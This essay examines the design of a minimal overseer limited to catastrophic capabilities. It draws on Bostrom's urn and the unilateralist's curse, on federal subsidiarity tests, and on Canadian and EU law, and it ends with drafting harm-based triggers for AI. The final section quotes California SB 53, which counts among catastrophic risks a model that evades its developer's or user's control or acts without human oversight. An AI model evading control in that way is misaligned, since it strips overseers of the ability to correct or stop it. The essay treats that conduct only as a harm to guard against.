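# Minimal oversight of catastrophic capability discoveries, and what federal systems teach about it

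## What is a minimal overseer, and why would anyone want one?

A minimal overseer is an authority that may intervene only against a short, defined list of catastrophic capabilities. It oversees lower-level actors, which may be companies and laboratories, states within a federation, or nations under a treaty. It has no power over anything they do outside that list, even conduct that its own staff think foolish or moderately dangerous. The case for such a body comes from writers on global catastrophe, some of whom hold that a few technologies are too dangerous to leave to many separate decisions. Most of the legal tools come from federations, whose lawyers have argued for more than two centuries about how to give some powers to a central government and withhold the rest. Since 2025, legislators and companies have also drafted rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that resemble parts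 of the idea.

The overseer is concerned with capability discoveries, the moments when someone finds that a model, method or technology can do something dangerous, whether or not they were looking for it. In *ASI existential risk* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) gives an example from biology. In the 2000s, researchers accidentally engineered a variant of the mousepox virus that was 100 per cent lethal to vaccinated mice.

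A minimal overseer differs from more familiar bodies. A general regulator, such as a food safety agency, writes rules for a whole field and can act on any hazard in it, large or small. A licensing body must give permission before anyone can act. For example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a medicines agency has approved it. Under a minimal overseer, people need no permission, and the overseer uses its power only when a listed danger appears. A world government would have general powers over everyone, on any subject it chose. A minimal overseer might also cover the whole world, but it could act only on the listed dangers, and much of the dispute about it concerns whether a body with worldwide reach could stay within that limit.

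The distinction between a minimal overseer and a licensing body is not always clear. An authority that must approve every large AI training run before it begins is a licensing body, even if its founders call it something else.

### Five choices in any design

Suppose the mousepox laboratory had worked under a minimal overseer. The founders would already have had to choose a trigger, the condition that must hold before the overseer may act. If the trigger had been "a virus that defeats a human vaccine", the overseer could not have acted on the mouse result, although the method might also work on human viruses. A trigger of "any research that makes a virus more lethal" would have covered the result, along with much ordinary work. Designers can also rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for danger, such as the amount of computation used to train a model.

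They would also have had to decide what the overseer may see. The researchers found their result by accident, so nobody outside the laboratory would have known to ask about it. The overseer could rely on them to report it, or it could send its own inspectors, who would watch many harmless laboratories to find one dangerous result. If the overseer saw everything, the people it watched would not consider it minimal, even if it seldom acted.

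Overseers can also differ in what they are allowed to do. An overseer might only be able to demand information, or it might be able to order a pause, seize materials or shut down a laboratory. The timing of these powers matters as much as their severity, since the power to stop experiments is of little use when the dangerous step is publication.

Somebody has to check the overseer. Designers must decide whether a court or a council of lower-level governments does this, and whether it does so before or after the overseer acts. But checks can also stop the overseer from acting when it should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that when any one of several parties can block an action, a single misjudgement is enough to stop it, and they cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security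 Council. If an overseer needed the consent of five parties in an emergency, any one of them could prevent it from acting.

The remaining choice is how the mandate can change. If adding to the list is easy, it may grow until the overseer becomes a general regulator, but if adding to it is nearly impossible, the overseer will only ever guard against the dangers its founders knew about.

All of these choices involve two kinds of error. A false alarm is an intervention against something harmless, and a miss is a failure to intervene against something dangerous. A broader trigger usually means fewer misses but more false alarms.

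### The vocabulary of federal law

In federal and European law, "competence" means the legal power to act in a given field, rather than skill. Someone in Lyon who orders goods from outside the European Union pays customs duty at a rate the Union sets, because the Union has the competence for customs and France does not.

The centre holds conferred powers only because a constitution or treaty lists them. Residual powers are all the rest. The United States Constitution lists the establishment of post offices, so the postal service is national, but it does not mention driving licences, so each state issues its own. The European Union has only the powers that its member states conferred on it, and they keep all the others. They also wrote into the treaty that national security remains the sole responsibility of each state. Proposing an overseer for catastrophic weapons therefore means asking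 governments for a power that they guard more closely than almost any other.

Pre-emption occurs when higher-level law displaces lower-level law. An American state cannot cap the price of an airline ticket, because Congress has barred the states from regulating air fares. In many fields where the European Union and its members share power, the members may legislate until the Union does, and then only on what the Union has left unregulated. Sometimes central law leaves room for stricter lower-level law. American states, for example, may require employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage.

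In these terms, a minimal overseer is a centre with one small conferred competence. All other powers are residual and stay with the lower levels, and the overseer's decisions pre-empt lower-level law only where the list applies. Federal lawyers would then ask whether even that competence belongs at the centre. Under the principle of subsidiarity, a higher level should act only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The case for the overseer has to be that there are dangers lower levels cannot handle well enough themselves.

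### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of that case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

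His main example starts with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If governments had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Scientists abroad would have discovered the method for themselves. After that, no government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world.

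The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world has limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems among states when vital security interests are at stake. And people have diverse motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

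Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold well below extinction because he wanted a level of harm at which even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept more of both.

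He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and a minimal overseer would suit some better than others. It fits best with "easy nukes" (Type-1), where a technology is so destructive and so simple that the apocalyptic residual will use it. Here there is a discovery to catch, and perhaps some time before it spreads. In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. An overseer inside one country could do little about that, because it would need authority over all the states concerned. "Worse global warming" (Type-2b) is a poor fit, because the harm accumulates from slight damage by a great many people, and no single act would meet a catastrophic trigger.

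The last type is "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), which Bostrom named after a conjectured kind of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. In this type, sensible, well-coordinated people misjudge a technology that has a hidden flaw and go ahead with it. He compares this to Castle Bravo, a 1954 American bomb test whose designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. An overseer that relied on the same calculation would have approved the test.

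Bostrom thinks that trying to change people instead of policing technologies would achieve little against easy mass destruction. Nobody knows whether a given black ball would need one willing user or thousands, and because that uncertainty is so wide, he suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. That is a reason for an overseer to monitor capabilities rather than people's character.

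Bostrom says that a general defence against black balls would need something like a world state with ubiquitous surveillance, and readers often take his paper as an argument for one. But he says explicitly that his argument supports only the powers to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and to settle disputes among states where failure would mean devastation. It does not support making states cooperate on many other matters. This is close to a minimal overseer, but there are two differences. As Bostrom notes, a single superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would meet the argument's requirements, so the argument does nothing to make the overseer legitimate. It also calls for protection against dangers that nobody has thought of, which a short, defined list cannot give. Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures, such as having a few closely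 monitored firms make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine, but he warns that they cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time.

Bostrom also doesn't think it is safe to wait until a black ball is in view. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Negotiating and building an institution takes years, but a dangerous publication might be misused within days. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

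### Fifty separate decisions

There is a simpler argument that doesn't use the urn. Suppose 50 jurisdictions each set their own controls on some dangerous line of work. Each has a 1 per cent chance of letting a catastrophe through over the next decade, and one failure anywhere harms everyone. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 50 avoid failure is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the chance that at least one fails is about 39 per cent. More generally, if N actors each fail independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

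| Chance that each jurisdiction fails | 10 jurisdictions | 50 jurisdictions | 200 jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The independence assumption matters a lot, because the chance that at least one of the 50 governments fails could be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, depending on how their failures are related. If they all copy the same safety code, they will tend to hold or fail together, and at the extreme they amount to one decision with a 1 per cent chance of failure. If their failures never coincide, the chances add up to 50 per cent. Some jurisdictions will also be less careful than others, and a developer refused in one country can move to another. A single lax jurisdiction with a 30 per cent chance of failure puts the total at 30 per cent or more, however strict the other 49 are.

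This can happen even when everyone means well. Bostrom and colleagues model a group whose members all want the common good and each estimate, with some random error, whether an initiative would do good or harm. The member with the most optimistic estimate acts first. If the initiative's true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, a single member has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. With four members, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about half. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

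They also describe ways to lift the curse that need no new authority. The parties can pool what they know, each can demand a wider margin of benefit before acting alone, or all can agree to abide by a vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. These scientists belonged to one profession in one country, and could find and talk to one another. Deferring to national law does not solve the problem when the effects cross borders, because the nation with the most favourable view of the initiative is the most likely to allow it, and the curse then applies to nations. This is the strongest reason for putting an overseer above nations.

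### Is the world growing more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post with the same title as Bostrom's paper, doubts the premise that small groups can do ever more damage with germs, bombs or computer attacks. Many people in technology make this claim, but Hanson had yet to see anyone produce a data series that showed it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who held in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than two thousand years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and the nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

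Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a partial answer. The hypothesis concerns every technology people might ever develop, so no record of past harm can test it in the usual way. A data series ending in 1940, for example, would not have predicted Hiroshima. Dangerous weapons are seldom found by chance. People find them through searches guided by scientific understanding, and the weapons seem absurd before that understanding exists. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, and he said so as an expert in explosives.

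In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen drops the yes-or-no question and asks how vulnerable the world is at a given date. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, in his judgement, bioengineering had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. That judgement is still not the series Hanson asked for. Nielsen also discusses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which either side can cite as evidence. By one historian's account, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, but its attacks killed dozens.

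Hanson also suspects that designing policies around very unlikely extremes makes for bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every remote scenario that calls for more governance, another may call for less, and he sees no good way to weigh them. He adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy response to early fears about nanotechnology. He would rather improve the quality of governance in general before relying on it for more.

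A simpler alternative, which Nielsen calls the best sceptical response, is to let people innovate and fix problems as they appear. Governments did so with the ozone hole and, in part, with nuclear weapons. Fire is perhaps the clearest example. Societies rely on building codes, fire-resistant materials and fire brigades rather than trying to make matches safe, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. Nielsen expects this approach to keep working well in the short term. But it assumes that dangerous capabilities arrive slowly enough for institutions to catch up, and he thinks very capable AI could speed up discovery so much that they no longer can. If he is right, a minimal overseer makes sense as a supplement to this approach, though not a replacement for it, in the few cases where the first mistake would be catastrophic.

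### One decider, wrong for everyone at once

Bostrom concedes that a global authority would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology captured it, there might be no rival left to show that a better way existed. A post on the economics site Econlib (2005) argues that totalitarian regimes are weakest at succession. While free countries exist, such a regime must expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall behind its rivals, and a move towards world government would remove that pressure. A Cato Institute essay against world government adds that people harmed by such a government's policies could not leave. Hanson, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, worries about a competent world government that has been given the wrong goals, whereas the usual complaint is about bungling officials. And if Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*,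 is right that totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims, an oppressive overseer would create more of the would-be destroyers it was meant to guard against.

These objections apply mainly to a body with general power. One that can only halt work on listed capabilities cannot tax anyone, run schools or choose national leaders, and the countries under it can still compete and offer refuge. This is true only as long as the body's mandate stays that narrow. An overseer strong enough to stop a determined state from building a weapon would have force or surveillance that its officials could use for other purposes.

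Honest error is a separate problem, and on this the historical record favours dissenters. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not clear from history that more conformity would have helped. Much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and most of those who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought that Daniel Ellsberg should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that older societies were perhaps so deferential that they benefited from some rashness.

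With 50 jurisdictions, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of catastrophe is 39 per cent. Adding an overseer as a second barrier lowers it to about 4 per cent, even if the overseer has a 10 per cent chance of missing the danger and, when it misses, misses everywhere. If the jurisdictions then grow careless because they trust the overseer, and each one's chance of failure rises to 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is about 9 per cent. With jurisdictions that careless, the arrangement would be worse than having no overseer only if the overseer missed the danger more than about 43 per cent of the time.

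False alarms, however, count against having an overseer. If 50 jurisdictions decide separately on a harmless and useful technology, at least one will almost certainly allow it, and the rest can learn from the result. An overseer that wrongly flags one harmless technology in ten blocks those technologies for everyone. If one in a thousand of the technologies it examines is catastrophic, it does more good than harm only when the harm from a catastrophe is more than about 280 times the benefit of a blocked technology. Ordinary hazards will rarely meet that standard, which is the best argument for leaving them to lower levels. The death of 15 per cent of humanity plainly could. If the trigger for review is precise enough that one in ten of the technologies examined is catastrophic, the required ratio drops to about two and a half.

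## How do federal systems decide what belongs at the centre?

Federations rarely have failure rates to work from when they decide which level of government should handle a problem. They rely on legal and economic tests, most of which depend on whether the harm stays inside one jurisdiction. Two hypothetical cases help to compare these tests. In one, a company finds that its new AI model gives people with little training serious help in making a weapon that could kill many thousands. In the other, employers rank job applicants with software that marks women down. Most people would want a government to step in in both cases, but not necessarily the same level of government.

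### A presumption in favour of the local

In *Subsidiarity*, Follesdal (2025) treats subsidiarity as a rebuttable presumption for the more local unit, so anyone who wants to move a power towards the centre has to show why. He finds versions of the idea outside Europe. The Confucian philosopher Mencius made the family responsible for people who could not support themselves, then the community, and the ruler only when both had failed. Among the Ganda, in what is now Uganda, a dissatisfied tribal head could withdraw from the central chief's jurisdiction. Follesdal notes that being able to leave gives local units more power to make a central ruler serve them. A minimal overseer could hardly let its members leave in the same way, because a member with a dangerous laboratory might be the one to go.

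In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper on whether a superintelligent AI could govern legitimately, Rost (2026) finds two grounds for subsidiarity in Follesdal's work. The first is that authority belongs at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. The second is that self-determination is valuable in itself, so a community may have good reason to keep a power even if the centre would use it more efficiently.

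Føllesdal (1998), in *Survey Article*, defined subsidiarity roughly as a matter of comparative efficiency or effectiveness. If that were the only ground for local powers, local governments would keep them only while they used them better than the centre could, and a sufficiently competent centre could take over almost anything. Self-determination gives people a reason to refuse central control even when the centre is competent.

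Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015), in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle*, base that reason on people's interest in controlling the institutions that shape their values and expectations. Spreading control widely also makes it harder for outsiders to dominate anyone. They think this supports some of the legal powers of French speakers in Quebec. The argument also has some force in the hiring case, since communities disagree about what fair selection means and whether employers may favour a disadvantaged group. It has almost none in the weapon case, because no community's way of life depends on helping strangers commit mass murder, and people in neighbouring communities lose their own self-government if someone else's decision kills them.

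Local control can also protect local oppressors. James Madison argued that a majority can form and oppress the rest more easily in a small community. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli add the example of South Africa, where defenders of apartheid long used one tradition of subsidiarity to justify the "homelands" into which the government forced black people. They conclude that a division of powers has to serve individuals, whatever it does for the governments between them and the centre. This complicates the hiring case, because if a local majority is content with software that marks women down, the women have a claim to the centre's protection even though no harm crosses a border. The United States has had a federal law against employment discrimination since 1964.

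Subsidiarity can require the centre to act as well as forbid it from acting. An article on E-International Relations, a website about world politics, calls the ban on unnecessary central action "negative subsidiarity" and the duty to act where lower levels cannot achieve certain ends "positive subsidiarity". A minimal overseer with no duty to act could ignore the weapon case and still keep within its mandate, but designers tend to worry about the ban instead.

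### The European Union's version

The best-known legal form of the principle is in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, in the text that the European Union (2020) has consolidated. Article 5(3) covers the areas where the Union and its members share power. There the Union may act only if two conditions both hold:

- the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objectives of the proposed action, whether at national, regional or local level;
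- the Union can achieve them better, because of the scale or effects of the action.

People often forget the treaty's condition about sufficiency. *Principle of subsidiarity*, on the EU's own legal website, EUR-Lex, explains that outside its exclusive areas the Union does not act unless its action is more effective than action lower down, which is a weaker restriction than the treaty's. Suppose national inspectors caught 80 per cent of biased hiring products and a European inspector would catch 90 per cent. The Union could take over on the website's explanation, but under the treaty somebody would first have to argue that 80 per cent was not good enough.

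In the weapon case the member states clearly fall short, because France cannot protect its people from a model that a company in another country has released. It is less clear that the Union could do better. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli point out that, on a strict reading of the test, the likelihood that Union action will succeed is irrelevant, and they suggest interpreting the test to include some plausible assessment of success. That matters a good deal for AI models, because once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and no authority can recall them. An overseer would satisfy this part of the test mainly by acting before release.

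Even when subsidiarity allows the Union to act, Article 5(4) limits how much it may do. Under this separate test, called proportionality, the content and form of Union action may not go beyond what the treaties' objectives require. An order to hold back the dangerous model until its developer removed the capability might well pass. A permanent ban on every model of the same size would probably fail if the narrower order worked. Proportionality would also be useful in the hiring case, where a duty to test the software for bias might be enough without a ban.

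Proportionality applies to everything the Union does, but subsidiarity does not apply where the Union has exclusive competence. If the founders of an overseer gave it exclusive competence, nobody could object in a particular case that a lower level could have handled the matter. But exclusivity would also stop the lower levels from making their own rules about the danger, and an overseer is most useful as a second safeguard behind those rules. Shared competence would keep both safeguards, but the overseer would have to show in each case that the lower levels could not manage on their own.

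Under the European Union's *Protocol on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2016), anyone who drafts a Union law must justify central action with qualitative indicators and, wherever possible, quantitative ones. Drafters could easily do this for hiring software by comparing how often it selects men and women in each country. They would struggle with a weapon that nobody has yet used, for the same reason that Hanson could not find his data series on the damage small groups can do. The procedure is also slow. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft, although the Commission may skip its own consultations in cases of exceptional urgency. This would work for writing an overseer's mandate, but not for deciding within a few days whether to stop a release.

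### Two tests from economics

Economists reach similar conclusions without appealing to self-government. In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), Wallace Oates set out what he called the decentralisation theorem. If a public service affects only the people of the area that provides it, and costs the same whoever provides it, letting each area choose its own level is at least as efficient as having the centre set one level for all of them.

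A small example shows how the theorem works and when it fails. Two states are choosing how strict a safety rule should be. One prefers a strictness of 2 and the other 6, and each state's loss is the square of the distance between the strictness it prefers and the strictness it gets. If each sets its own rule, neither loses anything. The best uniform rule is 4, which gives each state a loss of 4, or 8 in total.

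Now suppose that every extra unit of strictness in one state is worth k to the other. The best levels for the two states together are then 2 + k/2 and 6 + k/2. Neither state counts its neighbour's benefit, so each stops k/2 short, and their combined loss is 2 × (k/2)² = k²/2. A central government would count the spillover and set a uniform 4 + k/2. That is still 2 away from the best level for each state, so its loss is still 8. The centre does better when k²/2 is greater than 8, which means k is greater than 4. In this model, the centre should decide whenever the spillover k is larger than the gap between the two states' preferences, which here is also 4.

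The weapon case has an enormous spillover and very little disagreement. People do disagree about hiring software, and most of those it harms live where the employer is hiring, so that case favours local rules. However, one laboratory could test a hiring product for 50 states more cheaply than 50 laboratories could, contrary to Oates's assumption of equal costs. The states could share a laboratory and still keep the power to make their own rules about its results.

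The theorem also assumes that the centre imposes the same level everywhere. A central government that could set 2 + k/2 in one state and 6 + k/2 in the other would do better than both arrangements. In practice, central governments often lack the local knowledge to do that, or face pressure to treat every region alike. The theorem also takes people's preferences as given. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli criticise economic federalism in general for this and for ignoring unfair starting positions. Both criticisms apply to hiring, where the people the software marks down may already have less.

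In *Collective Action Federalism* (2010), the legal scholars Robert Cooter and Neil Siegel read the list of Congress's powers in the United States Constitution as answers to collective action problems, which states cannot solve separately. For example, before the Constitution, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax, and each state had an incentive to let the others pay.

In a simple example, each of five states can adopt a strict rule that sets it back 3 units and makes every state, itself included, safer by an amount worth 1 unit. A state that acts alone loses 3, gains 1 and is worse off by 2. If all five act, each loses 3, gains 5 and is better off by 2. But any one of them could then drop the rule, lose nothing and still gain 4 from the other states' rules. So the states may all fail to adopt a rule that all of them want. A central law solves this by removing the option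 of dropping out.

Controls on the weapon-capable model have this structure, because the state that imposes them may lose a valuable company while most of the safety benefit goes to people elsewhere. But a state that bans biased hiring software protects its own applicants whether or not other states do the same. Cooter and Siegel's approach therefore leaves hiring rules to the states unless employers start moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

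### Canada's national concern doctrine

Canadian judges have turned a similar idea into a legal test with defined steps. The constitution lists the powers of the federal Parliament and of the provinces, and lets Parliament make laws for the "Peace, Order, and good Government" of Canada on matters not assigned to the provinces. Under the national concern doctrine, this leftover power covers matters that by their nature concern the whole country.

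The leading early case was *R. v. Crown Zellerbach* (1988), in which a forestry company had dumped wood waste in sea waters belonging to British Columbia. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the federal law against such dumping by four votes to three. Under the judgment's test, which Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli quote, a national concern must have a "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility" that clearly separates it from provincial matters, and its impact on the provinces must be compatible with the constitution's basic division of powers.

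The Supreme Court of Canada tightened the test in *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021). In 2018 Parliament had set a minimum price on greenhouse gas emissions across the country. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged the law. According to the court's summary, they argued that they had their own climate policies and controlled their own natural resources. Six of the nine judges upheld the law.

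Under the majority's approach, the federal government must first show that the matter is important enough to the whole country to deserve consideration. It must then show that the matter is specific, different in kind from provincial business, and beyond the provinces' ability to handle. Finally, the judges weigh the intrusion on the provinces against the harm that would follow if Parliament could not act. The federal government must produce evidence at every step.

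Most of the restraint comes from the requirement of provincial inability, which has three parts. The provinces must lack the constitutional power to pass such a law, either together or separately. Leaving out one province must endanger the scheme in the others. And one province's failure to act must have grave consequences outside its borders. A serious risk of future harm counts as grave, but inefficiency and extra cost do not.

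The majority found all three in carbon pricing. The provinces could agree on a common price, but they could not bind one another to keep it. If one stayed out, its emissions could cancel the others' reductions, and polluting businesses could move there. Climate change would harm people far away, especially in the Arctic, on the coasts and in Indigenous communities.

The weapon case satisfies these requirements more easily than carbon did, because a laboratory in one province could cause an entire catastrophe, while one province's emissions are a small part of a global total. A Canadian government would probably not need the doctrine here, since Parliament already has power over criminal law. Biased hiring software would not meet the requirements. If Manitoba tolerates it, Ontario's ban works as well as before, and the injustice to applicants, however serious, is mostly confined to Manitoba.

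The doctrine has a drawback that the founders of an overseer should notice. Once the court recognises a national concern, Parliament has permanent, exclusive power over it. The majority therefore urged great caution, and Justice Malcolm Rowe, dissenting, regarded the doctrine as a last resort. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli cite the legal scholar Eugénie Brouillet, who thinks the inability test has encouraged centralisation, although one might expect the opposite.

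### The backstop

The carbon law had an unusual design, which the judges called a backstop. Each province could choose its own pricing system, and the federal price applied only in provinces the cabinet had listed. The cabinet had to base its list mainly on how strict each province's own system was. If every province had met the standard, the federal law would have achieved its purpose without charging anyone.

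The two-state example shows why such a design is attractive. With a modest spillover (k = 2), the best levels are 3 and 7. Purely local rules of 2 and 6 give a total loss of 2, and the best uniform rule, 5, gives a total loss of 8. If the centre sets only a minimum of 3, the lax state moves up to 3, the strict state stays at 6, and the total loss falls to 1.

A minimal overseer could work the same way. Each jurisdiction would run its own controls on dangerous models, and the overseer would step in only where those controls fell short. That would respect self-determination better than any single code, and it would let jurisdictions learn from one another's methods. But carbon pricing is easier to oversee. Officials can compare provinces' systems by price, and if they notice a weak one a year late, the extra emissions do only a little more damage. With a weapon-capable model, a year's delay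 could be long enough for a catastrophe to happen. The overseer would have to judge the quality of each jurisdiction's controls before any failure exposed them, which takes far more information than comparing prices.

Justice Suzanne Côté agreed that Parliament could set minimum national prices, but thought this law unconstitutional because it left nearly everything to the cabinet. Ministers could decide which substances counted as fuel, and under one part of the law their regulations prevailed wherever they conflicted with the Act. In her view, the cabinet therefore set the standards without any meaningful limit. Her objection would apply to any overseer that could rewrite its own list of catastrophic capabilities, because the courts would have no fixed limits to enforce.

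### Who describes the problem?

The weapon case belongs at the centre on all these tests. They mostly leave hiring software to lower levels, unless someone argues from individual rights rather than harm to neighbours. That is encouraging for a minimal overseer, because lawyers and economists with very different starting points would give it roughly the same job. The same reasoning also applies above the national level. A model that endangers other provinces endangers other countries too, so a national government is another local unit that cannot manage alone. *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups* observes that scholars still disagree about what counts as "local" and what it means to be capable.

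Justice Russell Brown raised a deeper difficulty in his dissent in the carbon case. The majority had described the subject of the law as minimum national standards for carbon prices. Brown replied that this description decided the case by itself, because only Parliament can set a national minimum, whatever the subject. He described the same law as one that cut emissions by raising the cost of fuel and charging industries for what they emitted, and regulating business within a province is ordinarily a provincial matter. Bankes, Leach and Olszynski (2021) also discussed the breadth of the subject and the use of "minimum national standards" in their commentary on the judgment.

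Anyone can use the same technique on the two AI cases:

| Case | Description | Level that should act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon help | Preventing attacks that could kill people in many jurisdictions | Centre |
| Weapon help | Supervising the product safety of a local company | Lower level |
| Hiring software | Protecting job applicants in a local labour market | Lower level |
| Hiring software | Setting one minimum standard for software sold everywhere | Centre |

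All four descriptions are accurate. The European test is open to the same manoeuvre, because it concerns the objectives of a proposed action, and the people who propose the action write those objectives. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice rejected Germany's complaint that a directive on bank deposit guarantees did not explain how it complied with subsidiarity. The judges relied partly on the directive's preamble, where the legislators had called a "harmonised minimum level of deposit protection" indispensable. No country can harmonise deposit protection by itself, so choosing that aim had already settled that the EU should pursue it. The legislators had also noted that the member states' own efforts fell short, but they measured those efforts against the aim they had chosen. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli quote the legal scholar Gareth Davies, who objects that European subsidiarity takes the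 centre's goals for granted and settles only who will carry them out.

The economic tests have the same problem. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli imagine a province that attracts businesses with lower taxes and weaker protection for workers. Its neighbours call this a race to the bottom that harms them. The province does not share their aim of redistribution, so it sees fair competition and no harm. People have to agree on what counts as a loss before they can calculate a spillover. Follesdal accepts more generally that subsidiarity helps only when the ultimate objectives are given. Burbidge (2017), in *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity*, goes further and sees a contradiction in a principle that trusts local bodies to decide for themselves while relying on a higher-level account of who should decide.

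The tests still have some value. The Canadian majority had a partial answer to Brown, since calling something a national standard satisfies only one part of the inability requirement. The federal government also needs evidence of grave harm outside the province, and a new label for hiring software does not provide it. Whether a province is "able" to set a national minimum depends heavily on wording, while how many people a weapon could kill, and where they live, depends on it much less. The founders of an overseer could therefore define its purpose as preventing death or destruction of a certain scale across borders. They should keep words such as "uniform", "harmonised" and "national standard" out of that purpose, because those words would let the centre win every argument about whether it was needed.

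## How can a catastrophic capability be written into a trigger?

An overseer's purpose, such as preventing mass death across borders, doesn't settle whether an official may act on a particular day. The founders also need to write a trigger for action. A good trigger would cover a weapon-capable model but not biased hiring software. There are four main ways to write one. The founders can describe the harm they fear, set a limit on a proxy such as the computation used in training, require tests for particular abilities, or list activities that are allowed only under the overseer's control.

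### Describing the harm

The most widely copied harm wording comes from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

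- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity and harm the model did not materially contribute to.

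This wording covers the weapon case and excludes the hiring software. But applying it before anything has happened requires someone to judge how likely 50 casualties are, and the definition doesn't specify the probability at which a risk becomes "material".

California could leave its definition vague because it only determines which risks developers must assess and write about. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the power to interrupt AI systems, notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's equivalent confers any authority to interrupt a model, even during a serious incident. That may change, since Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving the state emergency shutdown authority in November 2026, according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026). A draft federal bill by the AI company Anthropic would use almost the same figures to block a model's release, with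 a federal judge deciding on the evidence, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

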